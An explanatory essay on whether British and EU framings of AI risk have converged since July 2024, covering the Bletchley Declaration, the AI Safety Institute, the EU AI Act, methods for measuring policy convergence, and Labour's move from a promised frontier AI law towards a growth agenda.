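# British and EU framing of AI risk since 2024: are the two converging?

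## How did Britain and the EU describe AI risk before Labour took office?

In 2023 Britain's Conservative government became known for warning that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause catastrophe by helping terrorists build weapons or by slipping out of human control. The European Union was meanwhile finishing the AI Act, a general law on AI centred on health, safety and fundamental rights. Britain had left the Union in 2020, so it had no vote on the law and no duty to apply it. Labour won the British general election on 4 July 2024, and the Union published the finished Act eight days later, which makes that month a convenient baseline for asking whether the two sides have since moved closer together.

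### What a framing is

A government frames AI risk by choosing which dangers to stress and by describing whom they threaten, what causes them and what should be done about them. Two governments can agree on the facts about a technology and still frame its risks differently, depending largely on which example comes to mind first.

A program that sorts job applications can mark women down because it learned from the past decisions of a firm that mostly hired men. The risk falls on individual applicants, most of whom will never find out why they got no interview. The causes are ordinary ones, skewed records and an employer who did not check. A government with this case in mind will want rules for employers and software suppliers, checks on the data, and a way for rejected applicants to complain. It will give the work to lawyers and to the equality and data protection authorities. It has little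 reason to ask how powerful the program is, since even a crude one can do this damage.

A large model with enough biological knowledge to help somebody make a pathogen endangers everyone, including people who have never used it. The danger comes partly from a malicious user and partly from what the model can do, whatever its maker built it for. A right to complain afterwards is not much use. A government focused on this danger will want to test the model before its release, which requires biologists and staff with security clearance. It will watch the few companies that build frontier AI, the British government's usual term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and it may leave recruitment software alone.

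A government can act on both dangers, but expert staff and parliamentary time are scarce. A government that thinks first of AI helping someone make a pathogen will probably use them differently from one that thinks first of AI treating job applicants unfairly.

### Britain: existing regulators, then Bletchley

Britain had a plan for regulating AI before it adopted the catastrophe framing. In a March 2023 white paper (a formal statement of policy), *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, ministers proposed no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. They gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Ministers expected to later place regulators under a legal duty to "have due regard" to the principles, but would drop that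 plan if the voluntary version worked. The white paper gave people harmed by AI systems no new rights or routes to redress.

Ministers refused to assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies because they believed risk depends on use. They gave the example of critical infrastructure, where an AI system may do something dangerous or may only check machinery for superficial scratches. They argued that a regulator who knows the industry can tell these uses apart, while a general law passed too early would burden firms for little gain. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, also presented the approach as a freedom Britain had gained by leaving the EU.

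The dangers that the UK government chose to illustrate in the white paper were mostly everyday ones. It sketched six hypothetical cases:

- a pornographic deepfake that damages the person it depicts;
- a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity;
- a credit-scoring tool trained on biased data;
- household devices that record private conversations;
- disinformation that weakens trust in democratic institutions;
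- cyberattacks made faster and easier by AI.

Most of these could also have appeared in an EU document. Existential risk from artificial general intelligence (a system that could match people at most intellectual work) was included, but as one example, alongside biosecurity, of the "high impact but low probability" risks that a central government team should monitor.

By the autumn the emphasis had shifted to frontier AI. On 26 October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI Safety Institute, as Donelan noted in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee. On 1 and 2 November his government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The summit's purpose, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI.

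*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a joint statement by the governments at the summit, published by the UK government, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to meet again. The declaration is a political statement and doesn't require anyone to pass a law. It also acknowledged that policies might differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks, so Britain could remain without an AI law while the EU finished its own.

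The AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and researches their safety, opened on the second day of the summit. It took over from the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had started work a few months earlier. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives AISI's mission as trying to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers wanted the state to run some of the tests because whether a model can help with a weapon is a question of national security, and answering it takes very sensitive knowledge that companies do not have.

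The UK government's press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* named the United States, Singapore and the AI company Google DeepMind among the institute's partners. In its third progress report, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) said it had taken on 23 technical researchers and begun pre-deployment testing, which means examining a model before the public can use it. AISI is not a regulator. It does not certify any model as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one, and its founding paper made information sharing voluntary.

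None of this replaced the white paper. Ministers said that AISI would complement it, and existing regulators continued to handle everyday uses of AI. Calling the British framing of 2023 "catastrophic" is therefore shorthand for the risks that ministers chose to address with a summit and a new institution.

### The European Union: a law in tiers

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The final text opens with a statement of purpose, reproduced in *Article 1*, a page of the Commission's online guide to the Act. The Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and legislators included democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection under fundamental rights. The same sentence also lists aims that a British minister could easily have endorsed, namely a better-functioning internal market, wider uptake of AI and support for innovation. The Act is partly a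 trade measure, since it gives companies one set of rules for 27 countries.

The legislators sorted AI into tiers and attached different duties to each:

- Prohibited practices, such as the social scoring of citizens, which the Act bans outright.
- High-risk systems, which companies may sell and use if they meet a list of requirements.
- Systems with transparency duties. The maker of a chatbot, for instance, must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine.
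- General-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into many products. Their providers have separate duties, and heavier ones if a model poses "systemic risk", a term with its own legal test.

The Union's framing is clearest in its high-risk tier. The tier covers eight areas that legislators considered sensitive, including employment, according to the European Commission's *High-risk use cases in certain sensitive areas*. Employment is included because AI systems used in recruitment may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, according to the Commission's *Employment* page. Suppliers of high-risk systems must set up risk management, meet data quality criteria, write technical documentation and build in logging, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator. Tools that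 perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt, which partly addresses the British worry about scratches on machinery. However, the exemption never covers tools that profile people, as those that score job applicants normally do.

British ministers had used almost the same example as the Commission. The UK government's white paper described a fictional firm, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists candidates and may discriminate against groups that employers have passed over in the past. The danger, its victims and its cause are the same as in the Commission's account, but the remedy is different. Ministers wanted the equality commission, the data protection authority and the inspectorate for employment agencies to write joint guidance that the firm could follow. British applicants had some legal protection because the Equality Act 2010 already applied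 to discriminatory outcomes, but the supplier had no AI-specific duty to check for bias before selling the tool.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created the AI Office to supervise general-purpose models. The Office is part of the Commission's digital department and has no separate legal standing as an agency. Its tasks include developing ways to evaluate general-purpose models, watching for unforeseen risks and investigating possible breaches of the Act. It also has to promote the uptake of AI, help implement the code of conduct that the G7 group of rich democracies wrote for developers of advanced AI, and argue abroad for the Union's approach. AISI and the AI Office therefore overlap in evaluating powerful models, but only the AI Office's work was to be backed by a law.

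That law did not yet apply to any company when Labour took office. The member states approved the text in February 2024, after months of negotiations that Munch (2024), in *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office*, calls fierce. The European Parliament endorsed it in March and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, in May, according to the chronology at europeansources.info. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its main parts were due to apply later. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, lists February 2025 for the prohibitions, August 2025 for general-purpose models and, in the original timetable, August 2026 for most of the rest. Britain had no AI law when Labour took office, but its institute was already testing models.

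### A split that was never complete

The contrast between a Britain worried about catastrophe and an EU worried about rights is useful but too simple. The EU and six of its member states, including France and Germany, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, as did China and the United States. The Europeans could easily agree because the signatories list human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and data protection as "critically important" matters before they turn to frontier AI. The declaration also does not rank these concerns against the risk of catastrophe. Signing such a text is therefore weak evidence that two governments see the problem in the same way.

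The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act graded AI systems by their use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The rules on systemic risk were added late in the negotiation. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, says that "international approaches" had identified several dangers, beginning with "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same fourteen-word phrase appears in the UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration. The Bletchley summit ended on 2 November 2023, and EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act on 8 December. The drafters in Brussels probably took the phrase from the declaration, although both texts may go back to a common draft.

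The recital continues with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, offensive cyber capabilities and models that make copies of themselves, all concerns associated with the Bletchley summit. It also covers harm to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content, which come from the older European agenda. A recital creates no duties by itself, but this one explains duties set out in the articles. When the Union adopted the Act in the spring of 2024, it therefore put part of the "British" framing into law, which Britain had not done.

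Britain was also concerned about discrimination against people such as job applicants. In the AI Safety Institute's founding paper, the UK government listed four areas for early evaluations. Three were in line with the Bletchley summit: capabilities that help malicious users, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The other was societal impacts, which included biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination. The institute recruited Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, to lead that work. His team could research bias in a model and inform a regulator, but the institute could not order a company to remove the bias or hear a case from someone who had lost a job because of it.

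The dangers that Britain and the EU listed thus overlapped much more than their legal duties did. The table compares their positions under five headings.

| Point of comparison | Britain, July 2024 | European Union, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Mainly misuse of frontier AI (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons) and loss of control; bias, privacy harms and disinformation also listed | Mainly discrimination and unsafe uses of AI; systemic risks of general-purpose models, including CBRN risks, added late |
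| Interests protected | Public safety, national security and economic growth; fairness as a principle for regulators | Health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law; the internal market |
| Legal instrument | No AI law; five non-statutory principles for existing regulators | The AI Act, adopted and published, with no duties yet in application |
| Power to inspect models | None in law; AISI relies on voluntary cooperation from companies | Evaluations and investigations by the AI Office, provided for in the Act but not yet in application |
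| International partners | The Bletchley signatories, China included; the United States and Singapore as partners of AISI | The 27 member states; the G7, through its code of conduct; the other Bletchley signatories |

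## How can one tell whether two governments' framings are converging?

In July 2024 Britain and the EU named many of the same dangers but had put very different duties into law. Their framings have converged since then if the difference between them has measurably shrunk. To show this, a researcher needs to assess both sides in the same way on at least two dates, with a rule for measuring the difference. Similarity on a single date is not enough, because the two sides may have been that similar all along.

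### What to look for in a text

A much-cited definition of framing comes from Entman (1993), in *Framing*, an article on communication research. In his account, writers frame an issue when they pick out certain parts of it and make those parts "more salient" than the rest. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. According to Entman, frames have four functions:

- They define a problem, by identifying what is doing harm and at what cost.
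- They diagnose its causes.
- They make moral judgements about those causes and their effects.
- They suggest remedies.

His example was American news coverage during the cold war. Journalists presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned "atheistic aggression" and recommended American support for the other side. Not every text has all four elements, and a single sentence can contain several.

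The four functions help show where two governments disagree. When describing hiring software that discriminates, British ministers and the European Commission agreed on the problem and its cause but disagreed on the remedy. Counting the word "discrimination" in their documents would not have shown where they disagreed.

Entman criticised researchers who count positive and negative statements as if they all carried the same weight. Writers can make a point stand out by repeating it, placing it prominently or linking it to a familiar symbol. A coder who recorded only whether the government mentioned catastrophic risk would have found little change between the British white paper of March 2023, which mentioned existential risk in passing, and the Bletchley summit eight months later, although the government's emphasis had shifted a great deal.

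Omissions also shape a framing. Entman recounts an experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but when the same programme was described as leaving 400 to die, 22 percent did. The outcome was the same, but the first description left out the deaths and the second left out the survivors. A researcher comparing governments therefore also has to record which dangers, victims and remedies a text leaves out.

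### What counts as convergence

Political scientists have studied for decades whether countries' policies grow more alike. *Cross-national policy convergence* (Knill, 2005) defines convergence as any increase in the similarity of one or more characteristics of a policy across a given set of jurisdictions over a given period. This definition applies whatever the cause, but researchers who use it must specify which characteristics, governments and years they mean.

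They have often chosen differently. Heichel, Pape and Sommerer (2005), in *Is there convergence in convergence research?*, surveyed the empirical studies. These covered such different policy fields, regions and periods that Heichel and colleagues thought an overall assessment impossible. Part of the trouble is that "more similar" has several meanings:

- **Falling dispersion**, or sigma-convergence, means that policies vary less than they did before. Researchers often measure it with the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far values spread around their average. With only two governments, the standard deviation is half the gap between them, so dispersion falls exactly when the gap shrinks.
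- **Catching up**, or beta-convergence, means that laggards change faster than leaders. If Britain had weak rules and strengthened them more quickly than the EU did, it would be catching up.
- **Approach to a common model**, or delta-convergence, means that governments move closer to some reference policy, such as that of the best performer or an international code.

Knill also lists gamma-convergence, which tracks changes in countries' rankings. It isn't very useful here, because two governments can only keep their ranks or swap them.

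Two governments can also change a great deal without converging. If ministers in London and officials in Brussels both begin to talk more about cyberattacks but the gap between them stays the same, they have moved in parallel. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) distinguishes such movement in the same direction from convergence.

Whether policies appear to converge can depend on seemingly minor scoring decisions, such as how to treat a pair of countries when neither has yet adopted a given policy. Holzinger (2006), in *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis*, shows this with data on 40 environmental measures in 24 countries between 1970 and 2000. When she counted such pairs as dissimilar, she found strong convergence, with overall similarity rising from 3 percent of the possible maximum to 65 percent. When she counted them as similar,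 she found slight divergence, with similarity falling from 82 percent to 74 percent. She preferred the first rule because the countries had clearly been adopting more of the same policies over those decades.

In July 2024, no AI-specific duties yet applied in either Britain or the EU. A researcher who scored that as agreement would find divergence as soon as the first EU rules applied, even though legislators had settled those rules before the period began. It is safer to record separately what each side had adopted and what already applied.

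The choice of cases matters just as much. Holzinger found that 17 countries' limits on sulphur in gas oil diverged between 1990 and 2000, but converged strongly when Bulgaria was excluded. A comparison of Britain with the EU as a whole has only two cases, but adding or dropping a group of documents can reverse the result in a similar way.

Holzinger compared countries in pairs to address some of these problems. A pair scores 1 if both countries have a policy and 0 if they do not, with a sliding scale for numerical limits. This suits Britain and the EU well, because most differences in AI policy are between categories, such as a law or a voluntary code, that have no natural average.

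### Why two governments might grow more alike

If the distance does fall, the next step is to explain why. Bennett (1991), in *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?*, came to the subject after finding that different countries had reached very similar legal remedies for data protection. Holzinger and Knill later sorted the causes in the literature into five groups. The right-hand column below applies these to AI, using hypothetical cases.

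| Cause | How it works | What it could look like for Britain and the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonisation | Governments comply with international law that they have agreed to | Both ratify a treaty that requires the same tests of advanced models |
| Communication | Governments learn from each other, copy each other or work out answers together | Officials share a method for testing models, and each side then adopts it |
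| Competition | Governments adjust their rules to keep or attract business | The EU loosens a rule because developers threaten to leave for Britain |
| Imposition | A more powerful outsider forces a government to adopt a policy | A larger trading partner makes a change in AI rules the price of market access |
| Separate responses | Governments react to the same problem without consulting each other | A new model finds software flaws very quickly, and both sides increase their cyber testing |

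Harmonisation is a strong cause of convergence. In Holzinger's environmental data, countries converged more than twice as much on having a policy at all when international law required one (a score of 0.44) as when it did not (0.20). With Britain outside the EU, however, harmonisation is possible only where both sides accept the same treaty.

Competition can push standards up or down. Holzinger and Knill report a widely shared expectation that governments will drift towards the laxest country's standards when rules govern how companies make something. Rules about the product itself can push standards up, because a large market can keep out goods that fail its standards, which gives foreign producers a reason to meet them. The AI Act applies to companies that sell in the Union wherever they are based, so a British developer with customers there already has to follow it. That could make British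 ministers more willing to adopt similar rules, or less willing if they hope to attract companies that want to avoid the Act.

Communication includes one government studying another's experience, simple imitation by officials who do not want to be left behind, and networks of experts who come to define a problem in the same way. Communication is probably the easiest cause of convergence to find between Britain and the EU, since their officials attend the same summits and read the same research. The fourteen words that the AI Act shares with the Bletchley Declaration are good evidence of it.

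Such traces are important because two governments can adopt similar policies without influencing each other. Holzinger and Knill compare this to people opening their umbrellas at the same moment in a rainstorm. Bennett likewise warned against assuming that similar policies in two countries must have an international explanation. If Britain and the EU both start to stress cyberattacks in the month after a serious one, the attack is a likelier cause than diplomacy. Copied wording, records of meetings or an official's acknowledgement that one side borrowed from the other would suggest communication. Both causes may contribute, since two governments can discuss a shock while responding to it.

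### Four ways to measure the words

**Hand-coding** is the slowest method and usually the easiest to check. Researchers write a codebook with a definition for each category, and at least two people then apply it to the same passages without seeing each other's answers. Simple agreement between them is a poor test, because coders who use one category most of the time will often agree by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

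kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders read 100 passages and each labels 80 of them "misuse" and 20 "other". They agree on 84. By chance alone they would agree on about 68, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which indicates much weaker agreement than the 84 percent suggests. Even a high kappa shows only that the coders applied the codebook consistently, and the codebook itself may be bad.

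**Topic models** find words that tend to occur together and treat each cluster as a topic. A cluster with "pathogen", "weapon" and "chemical" would suggest a topic about CBRN risks. The method can process thousands of pages and may reveal themes that nobody thought to put in a codebook. But researchers have to choose settings that affect how many topics emerge, and they have to name the topics themselves. Topic models also have difficulty distinguishing a minister who warns of a danger from one who dismisses it, because both use the same vocabulary.

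Researchers can also choose the topics in advance. *Good AI for Good (2022)* searched the Nordic countries' AI strategies for sets of words representing the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. This makes the results easier to interpret but makes unexpected findings less likely.

**Text scaling** places documents along a single line according to how often they use certain words. In a widely used model called Wordfish, the logarithm of the expected number of times that word *j* occurs in document *i* is:

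a_i + b_j + w_j × p_i

Here a_i adjusts for the length of the document and b_j for how common the word is. The position of the document is p_i, and w_j shows how strongly the word separates one end of the line from the other. A researcher would hope that the line runs from "rights" to "security". But the biggest difference between an EU regulation and a British minister's speech may be the type of document. Words such as "provider", "shall" and "Member State" could easily dominate the result, and the line would then measure that difference instead.

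**Embeddings** turn each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This catches paraphrases that a word count would miss, such as "loss of control" and "systems that people can no longer switch off". But the claim that AI will help terrorists and a denial of that claim may score as close, because they share a subject. A high score also doesn't show whether two governments agree on the problem, the cause or the remedy.

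None of these methods measures salience well unless researchers design it to, for example by giving more weight to headings, opening paragraphs and ministers' speeches. Hand-coding is probably the best choice for comparing two governments with a few dozen central documents, and researchers can use the automated methods to check whether the coders missed anything.

*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis (2025)* combines a topic model with close reading of EU documents. It also reviews earlier work, including a study that grouped 12 of the earliest national AI strategies by topic and another that found significant differences in priorities between China, the EU and the United States but did not cover Britain. None of these studies follows both British and EU texts after July 2024, so they don't measure how far the two framings have moved since then.

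### Two existing lists of risks

A researcher who wanted to produce such a figure could take the categories from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which collects risks from existing frameworks in a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The March 2026 version has 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted in two ways.

One taxonomy groups risks by the kind of harm into seven domains, including discrimination and toxicity, misinformation, and malicious actors and misuse. The other groups them by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment. A terrorist's use of a chatbot to develop a pathogen would count as misuse in the first taxonomy, and as intentional harm caused by a human after deployment in the second. For loss of control, the coder would usually record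 an AI system as the cause.

Together the two taxonomies cover the first two of Entman's functions, the problem and its cause. Coders would have to add their own categories for moral judgements and remedies, and the disagreement between Britain and the EU is often about remedies.

The repository also separates different risks that people describe with the same word. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can mean that a model leaks personal data or that a government spies on its citizens. "Security" is also ambiguous in British and EU documents, where it can refer to attacks on an AI system or attacks carried out with one. The repository puts these in different domains. Some risks were hard to classify, however. The team could place 87 percent of the risks in the taxonomy of harms. Of the risks that they coded by cause, 21 percent went into "other" because the source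 was ambiguous about whether a human or an AI was responsible, or attributed the risk to the interaction between them.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024) (2024)* offers a finer set of categories. Its researchers read eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, along with 16 company policies, line by line and without using language models. They extracted 314 specific risks and arranged them in four levels, with four broad groups at the top. When comparing companies, they counted a category as half if a policy mentioned it without elaboration, which is a simple way to account for salience.

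The AIR taxonomy draws on no British documents, and its focus on government policies with some binding restrictions would have excluded much of British policy anyway. It also predates the EU code of practice of July 2025. The MIT categories are therefore a better starting point, though AIR could help coders subdivide a broad category such as misuse.

### An invented example

The table gives a made-up example in which coders have sorted every mention of an AI risk in British and EU documents into five categories, first for 2024 and then for a later year. Each number is the percentage of that side's mentions in that category.

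| Risk | UK, 2024 | EU, 2024 | UK, later | EU, later: general-purpose models only | EU, later: all AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 45 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| Loss of control | 25 | 5 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Rights | 5 | 55 | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| Manipulation | 15 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Jobs | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| **Distance from UK in the same period** | | **55** | | **30** | **55** |

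To calculate the distance, take the difference in each row, ignore the minus signs, add the differences together and divide by two:

distance = ½ × (sum of the absolute differences)

For 2024 the differences are 35, 20, 50, 5 and 0. They add up to 110, and the distance is half of that, 55. This means 55 percent of one side's mentions would have to move to other categories for the two profiles to match. A distance of 0 would mean identical profiles, and 100 would mean the two sides had no category in common.

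The result for the later year depends on which EU documents the coders use. If they use only those on general-purpose models, the differences are 20, 10, 23, 5 and 2, and the distance is 30, so they could report that the two framings have converged sharply. If they use all EU documents on AI, the differences are 35, 20, 48, 5 and 2, and the distance is still 55.

Another weakness of the figure of 30 is that the coders compared a broad set of EU texts in 2024 with a narrow set later. To show convergence on general-purpose models, they would also need a 2024 reading of the EU texts on those models alone. The AI Act already had rules on systemic risk by then, partly in language from Bletchley. If the distance on that narrower set was already 30 in 2024, it has not changed. The coders also need to keep the mix of British documents consistent, because a set of papers only from the AI Security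 Institute will contain far more about misuse than one that includes papers from the equality and data protection authorities.

The gap can also stay at 55 points while both sides move. Across all AI texts, the invented EU now gives more attention to misuse and loss of control and less to rights. Its later profile is 45 points from the British profile of 2024, 10 points closer than before. Britain has moved in the same direction, and the gap between the two is still 55 points. A researcher who took the British framing of 2024 as the common model would correctly report that the EU was approaching it, and one who measured the gap between the two sides in each year would correctly report no convergence.

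Percentages leave out volume. If the EU doubled the number of pages it published on every risk, each risk's percentage would stay the same.

### Why compare five things?

Measuring governments' language, however accurately, shows only what they say. Ministers can add a paragraph about loss of control to a speech in an afternoon, but passing a law that lets officials examine a model takes much longer and creates opponents. A useful comparison of Britain and the EU therefore covers the risks each names, the interests each protects, the legal instruments each uses, the power each has to inspect models, and the international partners each works with.

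A government's framing includes the dangers it lists and the causes it gives for them, which correspond to Entman's problem and diagnosis. It also includes the interests the government promises to protect, such as national security or fundamental rights, which are the clearest sign of its moral judgement. Entman's remaining function, the remedy, is part of the framing when a minister recommends it, but is conduct when Parliament or the EU enacts it.

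The other three points record that conduct, so that readers can check the words against it. A government that calls a danger catastrophic but leaves companies free to ignore it either believes voluntary cooperation works or has not acted on its own warning. International partners are the weakest of the three checks, because signing a declaration requires little of a government. Joint testing or the exchange of sensitive results is better evidence, since it takes staff time and trust.

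The legal instrument and the power to inspect need separate entries because governments agree more easily on having a policy than on its details. In *Theoretical framework*, a later book chapter, Holzinger and Knill expected the most convergence on whether countries have a policy at all, less on the type of instrument and least on its exact settings. Holzinger's environmental data fit that pattern, with average convergence scores per decade of 0.27, 0.24 and 0.12. Britain and the EU could both have an AI law and remain far apart if one law let officials demand access to a model and the other only required its developer to file a report. Whether officials use such a power also matters, because a programme's adoption is a poor guide to how governments carry it out.

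Two governments' conduct may well converge without their framings converging, and the reverse is just as possible. For example, Britain could give its AI institute a legal right to test models for the sake of national security, while the EU used a similar right mainly to protect citizens from discrimination. Or their framings alone could converge, if ministers on both sides gave the same warnings but only the EU could fine a company for ignoring them.

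## What did Labour keep and what did it change from July 2024?

In the 2024 election, Labour promised a binding law for the companies that build frontier AI, which the Conservatives had put off. By August 2026 it had not introduced one. It had kept most of the arrangements it inherited and made economic growth the main theme of its AI policy. A second Labour prime minister had also broken up the department responsible for that policy.

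### A law for a handful of companies

In *Kickstart economic growth*, the economic chapter of its 2024 manifesto, Labour pledged to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. It also promised to support the AI industry, remove planning barriers to data centres and set up a Regulatory Innovation Office to speed up approvals. The party's leaders evidently thought a narrow safety law was compatible with a growing AI industry.

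Peter Kyle, Labour's science spokesman in opposition, had already described the planned rules. Companies would have to report plans to train a model beyond a certain level of capability, test it under independent oversight and keep it secure. In February 2024 he also promised a statutory code on sharing test data, according to Edwards and Bond in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. His reasons resembled those behind the Bletchley summit, with more emphasis on democracy. He warned that unregulated models could help terrorists build weapons, spread misinformation and undermine elections.

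Kyle's main change was to make cooperation compulsory, where the Conservatives had relied on voluntary commitments from leading developers, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explained before the election. The two parties disagreed mostly about timing, because the Conservatives had not ruled out a law. In February 2024 they said legislation was likely at some point but that they would act only once they were confident about it, according to *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, a guide from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists.

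Labour's wording became vaguer soon after the election. On 17 July 2024 the new government set out its plans in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads out to open a session of Parliament. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) says ministers will "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The published text names planned bills in brackets after the promises they are meant to carry out. The Employment Rights Bill is named at the end of the sentence before the one on AI, but no bill is named after the AI sentence.

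The programme had more than 35 bills, but ministers did not propose a specific AI law, as Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported the same day. Edwards and Bond found nothing in the accompanying briefing notes about what such a law would require. Two weeks later Baroness Jones, a technology minister, was firmer, telling the House of Lords that the government "will establish legislation" with targeted requirements for a handful of companies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 30th July 2024* (2024).

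### Growth comes first

Kyle became technology secretary after the election. One of his first acts was to ask Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for a plan to exploit AI. Clifford's plan, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), came out on 13 January. It has 50 recommendations for expanding the British AI industry, spreading AI through the economy and improving products and services.

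Ministers said they would take forward all 50 recommendations in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, with slight reservations about two, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025). One concerned immigration and the other a collection of copyright-cleared British media for training models. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, endorsed the plan in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response*, writing that "this race is speeding up and we must continue to move fast".

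The Conservatives had already promoted growth, calling their own white paper "pro-innovation". Labour gave growth priority over safety, a change in what Entman calls salience. Sunak's best-known AI initiatives were a safety summit and a testing institute, while Starmer's was a plan for investment and adoption. In the government's foreword to the plan, Kyle said that Britain should lead in seizing AI's opportunities "as we have done on AI safety". He was treating safety as an achievement to build on and opportunity as the next task.

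Hogan Lovells' *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* also describes a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth", though the law firm still expected a bill limited to advanced models. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Decoding the UK's AI ambitions*, the government did nothing in its response to clarify the rules it had in mind.

### From a draft bill to no bill

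By then the government had already missed its first date for a draft bill, the end of 2024. A consultation was expected in late autumn 2025, but neither the bill nor the consultation had appeared by the spring of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. Its author, Lord Holmes, is a Conservative peer who has written his own AI regulation bill.

Expectations of an AI bill faded slowly. When Kanishka Narayan, a former technology investor, became the minister for AI and online safety in 2025, Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI* still listed a "forthcoming AI Bill" among his department's tasks. By March 2026 the Financial Times was reporting that the next King's Speech was unlikely to include one. The law firm Lewis Silkin, which relayed that report in *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026* (2026), concluded that Britain was "still in testing mode"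 on AI regulation.

The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), delivered on 13 May, includes a bill to strengthen ties with the EU and another on cyber security, but it does not mention AI. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* calls an AI bill "conspicuously absent" and describes a government spreading digital policy across many laws.

AI does appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), mainly under the Regulating for Growth Bill. Ministers wanted this bill to do two things:

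- **Strengthen the growth duty.** Leading regulators, such as the Health and Safety Executive, would have a clearer legal mandate to consider economic growth, and ministers could tell them what growth means in their field.
- **Create sandboxes.** Ministers could relax or suspend existing laws for a supervised trial of a new product, and make the change permanent if the trial went well. They were considering sandboxes for AI products across several sectors.

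The Prime Minister's Office said the bill was "not about deregulation" and promised safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised new duties for the most powerful AI developers, but the AI provisions in the 2026 bill instead proposed temporary exemptions from existing rules for companies with new products.

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. Britain added no equivalent duties, so the gap between the legal duties in force on the two sides grew.

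### The case for flexibility

On 20 May 2026, a week after the King's Speech, Narayan told the House of Commons that, to ensure responsible development, the government was building expertise in AISI, encouraging an industry that checks AI systems for their buyers and makers, and ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. A Conservative minister could have given much the same answer in 2023, apart from the name of the institute, which the government had changed in 2025.

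Narayan argued for this approach on the grounds that AI changes quickly. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, he told a committee on AI and human rights that arrangements suited to the past might not suit the future. He cited the Regulatory Innovation Office and the AI Growth Lab, a government initiative on sandboxes, as ways to build trust "in a dynamic way over time".

Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, replied that several witnesses wanted the state to manage risk earlier, when companies are still designing and developing a system, and asked how Britain did that. Regulation at the point of use works reasonably well when the danger depends on the setting, but much less well when a model could help somebody make a pathogen. For such dangers, ministers relied on AISI, which depended on companies to give it access.

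An MP raised a similar objection in the Commons on 20 May, asking Narayan whether voluntary commitments were enough if AI could pose existential risks on a par with nuclear or biological threats.

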